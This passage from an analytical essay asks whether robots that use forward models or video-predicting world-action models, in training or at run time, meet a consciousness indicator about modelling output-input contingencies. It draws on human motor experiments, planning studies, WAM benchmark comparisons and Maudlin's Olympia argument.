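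In the robots that Ma and colleagues trained, the forward model improves the policy and is removed before the robot acts. If direct policy learning is correct, the human forward model would instead be active during movement but contribute little to improving the policy, at least in this kind of learning. A robot designer could therefore not cite human learning as a precedent for training a policy through a forward model, but an assessor could still cite human movement as a precedent for running one while the robot acts.

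### Two meanings of "auxiliary"

In 2014, Martin Pickering and Andy Clark distinguished two views of how forward models fit into the mind. On the auxiliary view, forward models are special-purpose mechanisms with their own circuitry, separate from the core machinery of perception and action. On the integral view, prediction is itself the core machinery, so forward models are not an addition to it.

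Pickering and Clark use "auxiliary" in a different sense from the one in "auxiliary prediction loss". Their auxiliary forward model runs while a person moves, and the person uses its output. It would therefore meet the run-time reading of AE-2, which a robot trained with an auxiliary loss might not. The Kalman filter illustrates the auxiliary view fairly well because its forward model is a separate part that sends a prediction to the rest of the filter. PredVLA is closer to the integral view because observations affect it only through its prediction errors.

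The experiments with magnetic pulses fit the auxiliary view fairly well. People could still reach after the pulses disturbed their cerebellum or parietal cortex, but their aim was worse or they didn't make the usual corrections. But a brief disturbance of one area can't show that the rest of the brain works without prediction. AE-2 doesn't depend on which view is right, since the brain predicts as it acts under both views.

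Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, argues that movement arises from the continuous interaction of nervous system, body and surroundings, with no internal simulation of any of them. He says that researchers infer forward models from behaviour, and that with enough adjustable parameters they can fit such a model to any behaviour after the fact. He adds that researchers have not found one in the brain after decades of work.

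This criticism is somewhat persuasive against the Kalman filter in the experiment on unseen hands, because the filter needed an exaggerated response to force. It is less persuasive against the experiment by Miall and colleagues, where the errors reversed with the direction of the hand and disappeared when the hand was still. Someone who denies that the brain estimates the hand's position needs another explanation of why the reaches began as though the hand were where it had been 138 ms earlier. Mangalam could reply that a system can behave as if it had an estimate without containing one. But if he is right, people are conscious without having the model at all, which is a much larger problem for AE-2 than the timing of the model.

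### Corrections without awareness

People are often unaware of the corrections that their forward models support. Prablanc's participants adjusted their reach without noticing that the target had moved. People are also often unaware of implicit adaptation, whatever mechanism produces it. When a cursor follows a fixed path, most people whose hands drift away from it don't notice. According to *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (2024), a person can believe they are reaching straight ahead while their hand goes 20° to one side.

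So a brain can run a forward model and act on the result without the person experiencing either the prediction or the correction. Damage to the cerebellum points the same way. Patients with such damage overshoot their targets, coordinate their joints badly and no longer tighten their grip in time when they lift an object. They are nevertheless conscious, and able to follow an experimenter's instructions. (They may still have working forward models elsewhere, for example in the parietal cortex.)

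Forward models seem to affect what people experience. A touch feels weaker when the brain can predict it from the person's own movement. Miall and colleagues connect forward modelling with the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. Miall (2024), in *Motor imagery, forward models and the cerebellum*, also suggests that a forward model's output could be available as an imagined movement, since it represents what the movement would feel or look like. But a mechanism can change how strong a touch feels without being what makes feeling possible.

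The theories behind AE-2 don't require that people be aware of each correction. Hurley, for one, could accept that a creature keeps track of the effects of its actions unconsciously. The experiments on reaching and touch support the claim that people do this. But they can't test whether people need to do it to be conscious, because every participant was conscious throughout, including those whose predictions the experimenters had disturbed.

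## Does planning with a forward model count as use?

The experiments on reaching and touch concern movements that have already begun. A robot can also use a forward model to plan, running it before it moves to decide which movement to make. Butlin and colleagues distinguish planning from the two uses they consider characteristic of embodied systems. Their reasons are weaker than they look, at least for robots that plan the movements of their own bodies.

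### Choosing between three pushes

A planning robot proposes several actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and executes the action with the best score. Then it looks at the scene again and starts over. If $f$ is the forward model and $s$ the score, the robot picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_i}\; s\big(f(o, a_i)\big).$$

Suppose a block has to move 10 cm east, and the robot considers three pushes.

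| Candidate push | Predicted position of the block (cm) | Predicted distance to the goal (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| West face, centre | 8 east | 2.0 |
| West face, off centre | 7 east, 4 north | 5.0 |
| South face | 6 north | 11.7 |

The robot executes the first push. The block ends up 7 cm east and 1 cm north, and the robot plans its next push from there. The new plan starts from the block's actual position, so it corrects for the error without the robot detecting it. The robot could also compare the predicted position with the actual one, but planning doesn't require this.

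*EmbodiedSkills* (2026) lists several systems that plan in this way with learned models, from Deep Visual Foresight to V-JEPA 2. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), five saved versions of a policy propose actions, a world model generates a video of what each action would do, and a trained estimator scores the videos. Success on a two-armed robot rose by 8.4 percentage points on average when the world model was replaced with one that represented the effects of actions more faithfully. The proposals and the estimator stayed the same, so the gain came from the predictions.

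### What AlphaGo does and doesn't show

AlphaGo plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It follows many possible sequences of moves through its model, evaluates where they lead, and plays the move that comes out best. Because AlphaGo does this without a body, Butlin and colleagues conclude that planning with such a model does not imply embodiment.

That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't imply that planning can never satisfy AE-2. AlphaGo differs from a person reaching for a cup both in what its model represents and in what the model is for, so we can't tell from this example which difference matters. A robot that plans its pushes uses its model for the same purpose as AlphaGo, but its model represents a moving arm.

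One reply is that only the model's content matters, so a model that represents direct, systematic effects of movement on the senses counts, whatever the system does with it. AE-2 already asks for "some systematic effects", but that does not quite exclude AlphaGo. When AlphaGo places a stone, the stone is nearly always still there on its next turn, which looks like a systematic effect, although Butlin and colleagues doubt that a Go program's model must include any such effects. The reply works better if the effects must come from movement, as when a camera turns and the whole view shifts, because no move in Go changes where the program is looking from.

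The two uses that Butlin and colleagues favour don't imply embodiment either. A program that pays a company's bills might receive the bank statements two days late. It could predict today's balance from its own payments and correct the prediction when a statement arrives. This would be state estimation with a forward model, but the program, like AlphaGo, would have no body. If we excluded every use that a bodiless system could share, we would have to exclude state estimation too.

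Butlin and colleagues' description of Merker's midbrain theory is some evidence against the reply. They say the theory concerns a model used in "perception, action selection and control", whereas AE-2 mentions only perception and control. Choosing among candidate pushes is action selection, which they may have left out of AE-2 on purpose. They don't say so, however, and anyone who gives weight to Merker's theory has a reason to add it.

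Hurley's requirement is harder for a planner to meet. A planner represents how its input would depend on the actions it might take, but Hurley requires a creature to keep track of how its experience depends on what it actually does. A robot that discards its prediction as soon as it starts to push doesn't keep track of this.

### Where planning becomes control

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) gives model-predictive control as a classic example of planning at the moment of decision. The controller uses a model to find a good sequence of actions from the current state. It typically executes only the first action, then reads its sensors and plans again.

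A drone or a walking robot can replan in this way 50 times a second, using the same steps as for the three pushes. A limb moving at one metre per second travels 2 cm between plans, so each new plan corrects a movement that is still under way. Butlin and colleagues ask whether the models used to fly quadrotors serve motor control or planning, but in a controller of this kind they serve both.

AlphaGo therefore differs from such a controller in timescale and in what its model describes. A robot that plans once and then moves for several seconds without new sensor input is closer to AlphaGo in timescale, even if its model describes its own arm. As worded, AE-2 sets no maximum interval between plans. It would be odd to accept a robot that replans every 20 milliseconds but reject the same robot when a slower computer makes it replan every second. The slower robot does, however, give weaker evidence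 of the sort of motor control Butlin and colleagues had in mind.

### Comparing outcomes and imitating a forecast

Explicit WAMs also predict before they act, but they usually predict only one future, so they have no outcomes to compare. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) describes this future as an implicit goal.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, makes this distinction formal. Yu compares a policy that imitates demonstrated actions directly with a WAM that first samples a future and then infers an action from it. The main result assumes that:

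- both learn from the same demonstrations and receive the same information when they act;
- both can represent the true probabilities, and training finds them exactly;
- the WAM samples futures in the proportions it has learned, without favouring good ones.

Let $h$ be everything the robot has to go on, including the instruction. The WAM's probability of choosing an action is then

$$\int p(o' \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, o')\, do' = p(a \mid h),$$

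which is exactly the probability that the direct policy learns.

In the earlier demonstrations, the operators made nine clean pushes from the west for every slip from the south. One time in ten, the WAM generates a future in which the block goes north, infers a push from the south, and so reproduces the slip as often as the operators made it. A planner with an accurate forward model would push from the west every time. A WAM that always used the most common future would do the same, but only because most of the demonstrations were good. If the operators had slipped six times in ten, it would slip every time.

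Yu also proves that a forecast can't replace a forward model when different actions have different results. Suppose we ask about the two pushes equally often. A forecast has to assign the same probabilities for both pushes, and the best it can do is 0.5 each for east and north. A forward model assigns the actual result a probability of 1. The forecast therefore falls short by one bit of information per question, and training can't remove this gap.

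The complete WAM can nevertheless contain a forward model. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(o' \mid h, a) = \frac{p(o' \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, o')}{p(a \mid h)} .$$

For the push from the south, this gives $0.1 \times 1 / 0.1 = 1$, so the block is certain to go north. An ideal WAM therefore has the information a planner needs about every action in the demonstrations. It doesn't use that information to plan when it acts in its usual way, so it could meet the first clause of AE-2 without meeting the second.

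Even the information may be misleading. Suppose the block rests on a hidden belt that moves east or north at random, and the operator, who can see the switch, always pushes the way the belt is about to move. The recordings look the same whether the push or the belt moves the block. If a robot then chooses to push north, the block goes north every time if the push moves it, but only half the time if the belt does.

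Actions that nobody demonstrated are also a problem. In Yu's example, the demonstrators always take an action worth half a point. The other action is worth one point in one possible world and nothing in another. A learner that takes the other action with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)/2$ in the first world and $p/2$ in the second, so it loses at least a quarter of a point in the worse one. An imitator never takes it and can lose half a point. A learner could find out which world it is in by trying the other action once.

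These results apply to ideal learners with unlimited data. Real policies can still gain from predicting the future, as several of the experiments on prediction losses found. But such gains don't show that a robot compares the consequences of its actions.

### Two systems that can imitate or plan

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a system of the same name, which researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford built from a pretrained video generator. The network generates an action chunk, the camera images and joint positions expected at its end, and a value, which estimates how likely the task is to succeed from there. Used as a direct policy, the robot executes the actions and discards the rest. (The network generates all of these together, so the unfinished prediction may still influence the actions.)

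In planning mode, the policy proposes eight action chunks. A second copy of the network, trained further, predicts three possible futures for each chunk and five values for each future. The robot executes the chunk with the best combined value. On two difficult tasks, picking up scattered sweets and sealing one in a zip-lock bag, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points out of 100.

The second copy needed training on 648 recorded robot attempts, because demonstrations mostly show successes. Before this training, the model could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the bag's slider. This fits Yu's argument that a planner may need to learn from actions that good demonstrators don't take.

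The model in planning mode satisfies the first clause of AE-2 fairly clearly, because it predicts the robot's joint positions and the view from its wrist cameras, which changes with every arm movement. The researchers also tested a version that estimated a value directly from the current situation and a candidate action, and it scored lower. That version also compares actions, but it doesn't need to predict any input, so it gives less reason to credit the robot with a model of output-input contingencies.

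Whether the robot meets the second clause depends on how we read "control". The search takes 4.9 seconds on eight processors, and the robot then moves for two seconds without using the model or taking a new picture. The forward model determines how the arm moves but can't correct the movement once it has started.

The other system uses its forward model only when the policy's proposed actions fail a quick test. *τ0-WM*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, combines a policy with a simulator that predicts video and task progress for a given action chunk. The policy proposes four chunks, and the test measures how well each agrees with what the policy has learned. If the best one passes, the robot executes it. Otherwise the simulator predicts the result of all four, and the policy produces a new chunk using the most promising future as its target. In that case, the system first compares futures like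 a planner and then follows one like an ordinary WAM.

On two tasks with 20 attempts each, the robot succeeded 17 times out of 40 without any selection, 20 times with the quick test alone, and 24 times when it could also call the simulator. The four extra successes with the simulator could easily be chance. If this system meets AE-2 by planning, it does so only when its proposals look doubtful, unless being ready to consult a model already counts as using it.

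A planner can also predict and score futures without this affecting what it does. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested ways of choosing among the futures that Cosmos Policy generates in simulated kitchens. Two of these methods used a vision-language model to score the predicted outcomes. One gave all four candidates the same score at 60% of decisions, and the other did at 79%. In these ties the robot took the first candidate, as it would have without the predictions.

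Better scores could have helped only occasionally. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues tried 16 candidate actions in each of 48 situations. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for choosing the best candidate in hindsight. In 42 of the situations, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference.

### Planning only during training

An agent can also plan while it learns and then act without planning. Hamrick and colleagues call this background planning. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) is an early example, and the Dreamer agents train their policies similarly.

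MuZero normally searches through its model both to learn and to act. Hamrick and colleagues tested these uses separately on eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated bodies, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full system 100. A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute what the policy should learn, had a median score of 46.7. Deeper search for the same purpose raised the median to 68.5, still with no search when choosing actions. They conclude that planning helps most during learning.

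A policy trained in this way keeps the planner's answers but not the comparison that produced them. Suppose the goal in the example moves from 10 cm east to 10 cm north. The predictions for the three pushes stay the same, but their distances from the goal become 12.8, 9.2 and 4 cm, so a planner switches to the south face at once. A policy that learned only to push the block east goes on pushing from the west. It could have learned to handle both goals, but then the planner must have worked through both in advance. (Planning at run time has limits too. Hamrick and colleagues found that it could make up for small changes in the environment but did not by itself produce strong generalisation.)

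Background planning is a stronger candidate for use in control than an ordinary prediction loss, because the model's predictions determine which actions the policy learns to prefer, as they did in AdA. But this happens before the robot faces the block, so the model can't help correct the push if it goes wrong.

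## Do robots act differently when they predict the future at run time?

MuZero's search helped most during training. In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about robots that predict the future by generating video. Within months, other teams replied that this conclusion holds only under familiar conditions.

### Four versions of one policy

Yuan and colleagues compared four versions of their policy. Fast-WAM is the latent version. The two explicit versions generate video, either together with the actions (the joint version) or before them (the video-first version). The fourth version has the same architecture as Fast-WAM, but its robot training includes no video loss.

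| Success rate (%) | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (latent) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video-first | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| No video loss | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Generating a future at run time changed the success rate by at most 1.2 points, raising it on one benchmark and lowering it on the other. Leaving out the video loss lowered it by 8.0 and 4.1 points. On a real robot that learned to fold towels from 60 hours of demonstrations, the version without the video loss succeeded in 10% of attempts. The other three versions did much better, with similar results. The video-first version succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM folded faster and computed each set of actions in 190 milliseconds instead of 810.

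Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly by improving the policy's representations during training. Their comparison could even understate this benefit, since the version without the video loss also started from weights trained to generate video.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, however. These are some of the RoboTwin results, averaged over clean and randomised scenes:

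| Success rate (%) | Fast-WAM | Joint | Video-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a stapler | 93.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Put a can in a basket | 70.0 | 36.5 | 32.5 |
| Open a microwave | 53.5 | 8.5 | 53.5 |
| Move a stapler to a pad | 70.5 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Put a mouse on a pad | 86.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 |

Policies that generate a future at run time do much worse than other policies on some tasks and clearly better on others, so policies with nearly the same average results can behave quite differently.

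### Unfamiliar conditions

Yuan and colleagues tested the policies in the same kinds of scenes the policies had trained on. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same architecture but also tested the policies under conditions absent from training. Their explicit and latent policies differ only in whether the part that produces actions can use information from the part that predicts the future.

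| Success rate (%) | Explicit | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changed conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, seen only in video | 69.90 | 5.90 |

On familiar tasks they found the same near-equality as Yuan and colleagues. The latent policy fell behind in every other test.

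To test the policies on new tasks, Zhou and colleagues withheld one of LIBERO's four task sets at a time and trained on the other three. In the video-only condition, the policy also received recordings of the withheld tasks without the robot's actions, so only the video part could learn from them. Adding these recordings raised the explicit policy's success rate by almost 64 percentage points and the latent policy's by less than four.

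How each policy's parts are connected probably explains most of this difference. In the explicit policy, the action part has learned from other tasks how to turn a predicted future into movements. If the video part learns to predict the future in a new task, the action part can use that prediction straight away. In the latent policy, the new recordings can only change how the network processes the current image, and there are no recorded actions from which the action part could learn to use the result.

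Zhou and colleagues tested the latent and explicit policies on a real two-armed robot and scored each attempt by the share of subgoals the robot completed. Under familiar conditions, the latent policy scored 87.6% and the explicit policy 87.0%. After changes to lighting, layout or background, the latent policy scored 25.2% and the explicit policy 68.3%.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Faster-WAM*, had reported a similar gap in August. On LIBERO-Plus, Fast-WAM succeeded in 49.1% of attempts and a joint version in 66.3%. Tang and colleagues built two policies whose action parts could read the generated future and, for each, a matching control whose action part could not. On LIBERO-Plus, the policies that could read the future scored 16.1 and 14.9 points higher than their controls. On familiar tasks with a simulated humanoid, they scored 2.3 and 4.0 points lower. Three teams have now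 found gaps of 14 to 17 points on LIBERO-Plus. In November, *WAMotor* (2026), a paper on faster action generation, still presented both positions, attributing to Fast-WAM the view that the benefit arises mainly in training and to Faster-WAM the finding that removing run-time futures can make a policy less robust.

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap. They trained policies on DROID, a collection of real robot demonstrations from 564 scenes, and tested them in scenes outside that collection. In simulation, a video-first policy succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and Fast-WAM in 9.2%. On a real robot the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. Fast-WAM often handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or abandoned the right object after failing to grasp it.

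However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the future at run time. The video-first policy used prompt guidance, which makes generated video follow the instruction more closely, and Fast-WAM has no equivalent when it acts. In many of its failures, Fast-WAM didn't follow the instruction, so guidance could account for part of the gap.

### One pass over noise

An explicit WAM generates video by removing noise in steps, and its action part reads the unfinished video along the way. Zhou and colleagues tested how many of the ten steps the action part needs by stopping the video part of a trained explicit policy early. The action part then had to keep using the last features it had received.

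On one set of LIBERO tasks, a single video step was enough for the policy to beat the latent policy by 26.4 points under changed conditions and by 89.8 points on new tasks seen only in video. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any test and lowered the success rate under changed conditions.

At that single step, the network receives the current image, the instruction and random noise in place of the future frames, so it hasn't yet produced any picture of the future. Zhou and colleagues built a policy called Simple-WAM around this step. During half of its training, the future frames consist entirely of noise, so the video part gets far more practice with the input it will receive at run time. On LIBERO-Plus, Simple-WAM succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, 12 points more than the explicit policy and 26 more than the latent one. It takes 75 milliseconds to produce a set of actions, compared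 with 287 for the explicit policy and 62 for the latent one.

Faster-WAM uses nearly the same method. It also makes one pass over noise, and its action part reads the resulting features at eight of its 30 layers. Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 73.6% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 51.0% for a version they trained from scratch with the same design but no tokens for future frames. Most of the improvement over Fast-WAM must therefore come from those tokens.

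Is this pass a prediction at all? The way these networks learn gives part of the answer. In training, the network receives a mixture of the real future $o'$ and noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,o' + \tau\,\epsilon ,$$

and has to output the difference $\epsilon - o'$. When $\tau = 1$, the mixture is all noise and contains no information about the future. The network can't know which future is coming, so the output with the smallest expected squared error is the noise minus the average future. Subtracting this output, $v$, from the noise therefore gives

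$$\epsilon - v(\epsilon \mid o, l) = \mathbb{E}[\,o' \mid o, l\,],$$

as Kapoor and colleagues prove. The answer is the same whatever noise the network received. An ideal network that makes one pass over noise therefore computes the average of the instruction-conditioned forecast.

That average may not be a possible future. Suppose the block slides 10 cm east in nine of ten demonstrations and 10 cm north in the tenth. Its average final position is 9 cm east and 1 cm north, where it never stopped. If the network predicts a picture, the average shows a strong image of the block to the east and a faint one to the north.

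The action part reads features that the network computes on the way to its output, so it doesn't read this average either. These features might help for a simpler reason, such as the extra tokens giving the network more room to compute. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the noise with zeros or learned placeholder vectors, while still training the video part to predict.

| Success rate (%), one set of LIBERO tasks | Noise | Placeholders | Zeros |
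|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | 87.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.8 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| New tasks, seen only in video | 97.2 | 10.6 | 9.8 |

In the second and third tests, placeholders and zeros did little better than the latent policy, which scored 87.4% and 6.2%. Extra tokens therefore help much only if they are of the kind from which the network has learned to predict video.

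The tests with new tasks are even stronger evidence that these features contain a forecast. The recordings without actions could only teach the network how scenes develop in those tasks. Simple-WAM then performed the tasks, so some of what it had learned about how they unfold must have reached its action part. The single pass is the obvious route, since a latent policy trained on the same recordings gained almost nothing.

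The pass therefore seems to count as a run-time forecast, though a crude one, because the robot computes it while acting and its movements depend on it. But the robot has no expected image to compare with the next camera image. A prediction could be made from the features, as it could from the Dreamer agents' recurrent state. This makes Simple-WAM hard to classify as explicit or latent, since it uses a forecast but generates no video of the future.

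An average future is also not always good enough. Kapoor and colleagues tried one-pass conditioning on noise. On LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, it worked as well as generating the whole future, but on DROID the resulting policy succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. LIBERO demonstrations of a task look much alike, so the average future is close to what will happen. In DROID, people did similar things in many different ways. By a rough pixel-based measure, futures generated from random noise differed from the recorded ones more than ten times as much in DROID as in LIBERO.

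Blurring is at most part of the explanation, because generating a complete future from random noise during action training hardly helped. The generated video might show the gripper approaching from the left when it approached from the right in the recorded action. A policy can learn little from such a pair, and may learn to ignore the video.

The iWAM policy avoids this mismatch. Its video network learns to convert a future into the noise that would generate it, and to go from noise back to a future in one step. During action training, iWAM finds the noise for the recorded future and passes the features of that step to the action part. When the robot acts, it has no recorded future, so it starts from random noise and gets features for one possible future instead of the average. It succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID attempts, close to the 96.7% for the policy that generates the whole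 video. So a robot can do well without generating video of the future, provided its features represent a particular future and it learned to act on futures that matched the actions.

### Interfering with the forecast

Most of these comparisons are between separately trained policies, which may differ in more than whether they can use a predicted future at run time. Kapoor and colleagues found signs of this on LIBERO-PRO. When action training could change the video network's weights, the video-first policy averaged 51.6% under changed conditions and Fast-WAM averaged 44.5%. When they trained the video network first and then froze it, the averages were 54.4% and 51.3%, so freezing more than halved the gap.

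They suggest that action training changes the shared weights more when the policy can't read a predicted future, so the video network loses more of what it had learned. If they are right, some of the apparent benefit of run-time prediction in explicit WAMs actually comes from how training affects the weights. This can't be the full explanation, because freezing the video network lowered Fast-WAM's success rate on DROID from 9.2% to 1.7%.

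Changing the forecast inside a trained policy avoids the problem. Tang and colleagues did this with their two policies that can read the generated future. Each policy represents the future in an earlier and a later part. They mixed noise into both parts in one test and swapped the parts in another, leaving the current image unchanged in both tests.

Even the strongest noise changed the policies' actions by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. Swapping the parts throughout the generation process changed the actions by about 2% on familiar tasks and by 13% to 14% under changed conditions. It lowered success by 6 to 11 points on the familiar tasks and by 24 to 32 points under changed conditions.

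These policies depend on their forecasts when they act. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies mainly use the order of events in the forecast and hardly use its exact content. That makes sense for a pushing task, because a blurred video of a block sliding east still shows which way the block should go, but reversing the frames makes the block slide west. The conclusion also fits the finding that a single pass over noise is enough, and the small effects that Ma and colleagues saw when they added noise to a predicted future.

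The two tests aren't quite comparable, however. These networks learn by removing noise from video, so their training includes noisy futures but never futures in the wrong order. A policy could fail on a misordered future simply because it is unfamiliar. The drop in success shows that the forecast affects the policy's actions, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary forecast helps.

The part of the forecast that matters most seems to change during a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the near, middle and distant parts of the forecast separately, on a real robot doing tasks such as packing objects and handing over a plate. Disturbing the middle and distant parts did the most harm while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. The near part mattered more during grasping and placing. The researchers also compared a joint policy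 with a version that couldn't read the forecast. A larger share of that version's failures came before it touched the object. Shares like these are weak evidence, since a policy that fails less often early on will have a larger share of late failures even if it is no worse at grasping.

### The same weights with and without a future

*Utility-WAM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to act both with and without access to the future it generates, then ran both modes from identical starting positions. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference between them must come from what the network does at run time.

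Access to the predicted future made hardly any difference on average. It raised success on LIBERO from 97.4% to 98.2% and lowered it on RoboTwin from 91.9% to 91.1%. It added 2.4 points on LIBERO's longest tasks, and it changed the result by no more than one point on 26 of the 50 RoboTwin tasks. But success fell sharply on two tasks, by 54 points for pressing a stapler and by 34 for putting a can in a basket. Both of Yuan and colleagues' future-generating policies also did badly on these two tasks, so the failures are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

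Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of a forecast by how it changes the action. Let $r$ be the difference between the demonstrated action and the one the robot would choose without a future, and let $d$ be the change that the forecast makes. The squared error then falls by

$$\|r\|^2 - \|r-d\|^2 = 2\,r\cdot d - \|d\|^2 .$$

Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 10 cm and the robot would move it 8 cm without a forecast, so $r = 2$. If the forecast adds 1 cm, the squared error falls by 3. If it adds 5 cm, the squared error rises by 5, even though the change is in the right direction. A forecast can therefore increase the error by changing the action in the wrong direction or by changing it too much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on precise tasks, where small errors matter more, to imperfect video.

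Adding a small network that corrects the action after the forecast has changed it reduced the two large losses to 6 and 14 points. A trained gate also decides, before the robot generates any video, whether a future is likely to improve the action. With the gate, the robot generates a future at only 24.5% of decisions on RoboTwin, with a success rate of 93.3%, and at 87% of decisions on LIBERO, with a success rate of 98.9%. It therefore makes most of its RoboTwin decisions as a latent policy would, without a run-time prediction.

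Tests on real robots gave similar results. The shared network succeeded in 47 of 60 attempts without a predicted future and 45 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. It succeeded in 50 with the correction, and in 53 with both the correction and the gate.

Utility-WAM is the cleanest test of how a forecast affects action at run time, but it covers only conditions like those in training. The large advantages of explicit policies appeared under unfamiliar conditions, mostly in comparisons between separately trained networks. Running the same weights with and without a forecast on LIBERO-Plus would show how much of that advantage comes from run-time prediction. Tang and colleagues' swaps suggest that the share is considerable, because the same interference reduced performance much more under changed conditions.

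### Forecasts of what should happen

Many of these robots therefore use predictions at run time, but whether they meet AE-2 also depends on what they predict. In Faster-WAM, the action part uses features from the video part, but the video part receives no information about the action. Zhao and colleagues designed it this way so that the robot can compute the forecast once and reuse it while it works out the action. As a result, the forecast is the same whatever action the robot is about to take.

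The same is true of Simple-WAM's single pass, which the robot completes before it has chosen an action. iWAM's features represent a particular future, but that future is selected by random noise rather than by a candidate action. A robot that depends on such a forecast isn't yet using an output-input model.

One of Tang and colleagues' policies comes closer. Its video part reads the action while the network is still generating it, and its action part reads the video. The predicted future can therefore reflect the movement the robot is preparing, and the movement can change in response. In principle this is a forward model that helps control the robot before it moves. But relative to its control, this policy gained slightly less from reading the future than the policy whose video part doesn't read the action. The swaps also tested only whether the future affects the action. To work as a forward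 model, the network would also have to predict a different future when the action is different, and the swaps didn't test that.

There is a better argument for crediting explicit WAMs with knowledge of output-input contingencies. To turn a predicted future into movements, the action part has to represent which movements bring about which changes in the image. It works like an inverse dynamics model, and it does so while the robot acts. Zhou and colleagues' tests with new tasks suggest that this knowledge is fairly general, because the explicit policy completed most of the tasks that it had seen only in video, without ever receiving the actions for them. (The robot arm was the same, and many of the movements must have been similar to those in other tasks.)

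AE-2 requires a model of output-input contingencies but doesn't specify the direction in which it must run. If the indicator is read literally, an inverse model that selects every movement could satisfy both clauses. It fits less well with the uses that Butlin and colleagues describe, because those require an expected input and an inverse model supplies an action. An inverse model could identify which push would explain a change that has already happened, and the robot could compare that push with the one it made, but none of these policies makes that comparison. They are therefore at best borderline cases of AE-2, and their status depends more on how they turn predicted futures into movements than on the predictions themselves.

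Success rates can't show whether a robot meets AE-2, because AE-2 doesn't require that using a model improve performance. A robot uses a forecast just as much when the forecast makes it fail to press a stapler as when the forecast helps it with a longer task. If a latent policy improved enough to match explicit policies on LIBERO-Plus, it would be no closer to meeting a run-time reading of AE-2. The experiments give engineers a reason to keep forecasts running in robots that have to work in unfamiliar places, but this could make a robot much more reliable without the robot keeping track of the effects of its own actions.

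## Can a model used only in training satisfy a functionalist?

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. For them, whether a robot uses a forward model depends on the model's role in the robot. Ma and colleagues' policies are a good test because each learns with a branch that predicts the results of its own actions, and the engineers delete that branch before the robot acts. Could the deleted branch, or whatever it left behind, still have the role that AE-2 requires?

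The answer depends on what determines a state's functional role. On a computational reading, the role depends only on what the system currently computes, and perhaps on what it would compute given different inputs. On a historical reading, a state's role is whatever evolution, learning or design selected it to do. On an implicit reading, the policy has absorbed information about the effects of its actions and uses it whenever it acts, without a separate predictor.

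### What the robot computes, or would compute

Butlin and colleagues' working hypothesis is about performing computations, so the computational reading fits it best. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* presents a similar thesis, that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. A branch deleted after training performs no computations, but a functionalist may also care about computations that a system would perform in other circumstances, and so may care about parts that are currently idle.

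Maudlin (1989) argues in *Computation and Consciousness* that idle parts can't affect experience. An experience at a particular time, such as a toothache at 12:05, should depend on what is physically happening in the person at that time. A computational theory of consciousness adds two claims: any system that runs the right program on the right data has the experience, and no system has it without performing some non-trivial computation. Maudlin describes a machine for which these three claims can't all be true.

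1. A clockwork computer called Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, each full or empty. We suppose that Klara has a toothache when it runs a certain program on a certain pattern of troughs.
2. Maudlin puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them and replaces Klara with an arm that travels along the row. The arm fills and empties the same troughs in the same order, but it would do so whatever they contained. It performs no real computation, so it has no toothache.
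3. Each trough then gets a float, and a chain connects the float to a spare copy of Klara with a wooden block jamming its gears. If a trough held anything unexpected, its float would move, pull out the block and start that copy, which would carry on correctly. The whole machine, Olympia, now responds to every pattern as the program requires. It therefore runs the program and has the toothache.
4. With the original pattern, though, no float moves and the spare copies stand still. Olympia does just what the arm did alone. If experience depends on current activity, either both have the toothache or neither does.

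Maudlin concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for consciousness. One could reply that Olympia's activity differs from the arm's, because Olympia would do different things with other patterns. Maudlin answers that if we remove pins from a pinball table that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, although it would now behave differently after a different launch. The chains might also rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. The spare copies could then no longer take over, so a computational theory implies that the toothache stops, even though no moving part has changed.

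A prediction branch that engineers leave in a robot but switch off is like one of the jammed copies. If Maudlin is right, it can't affect any experience the robot may have, because it isn't part of what the robot is doing now. The same is true of a deleted branch and of the predictions a branch made in training months ago.

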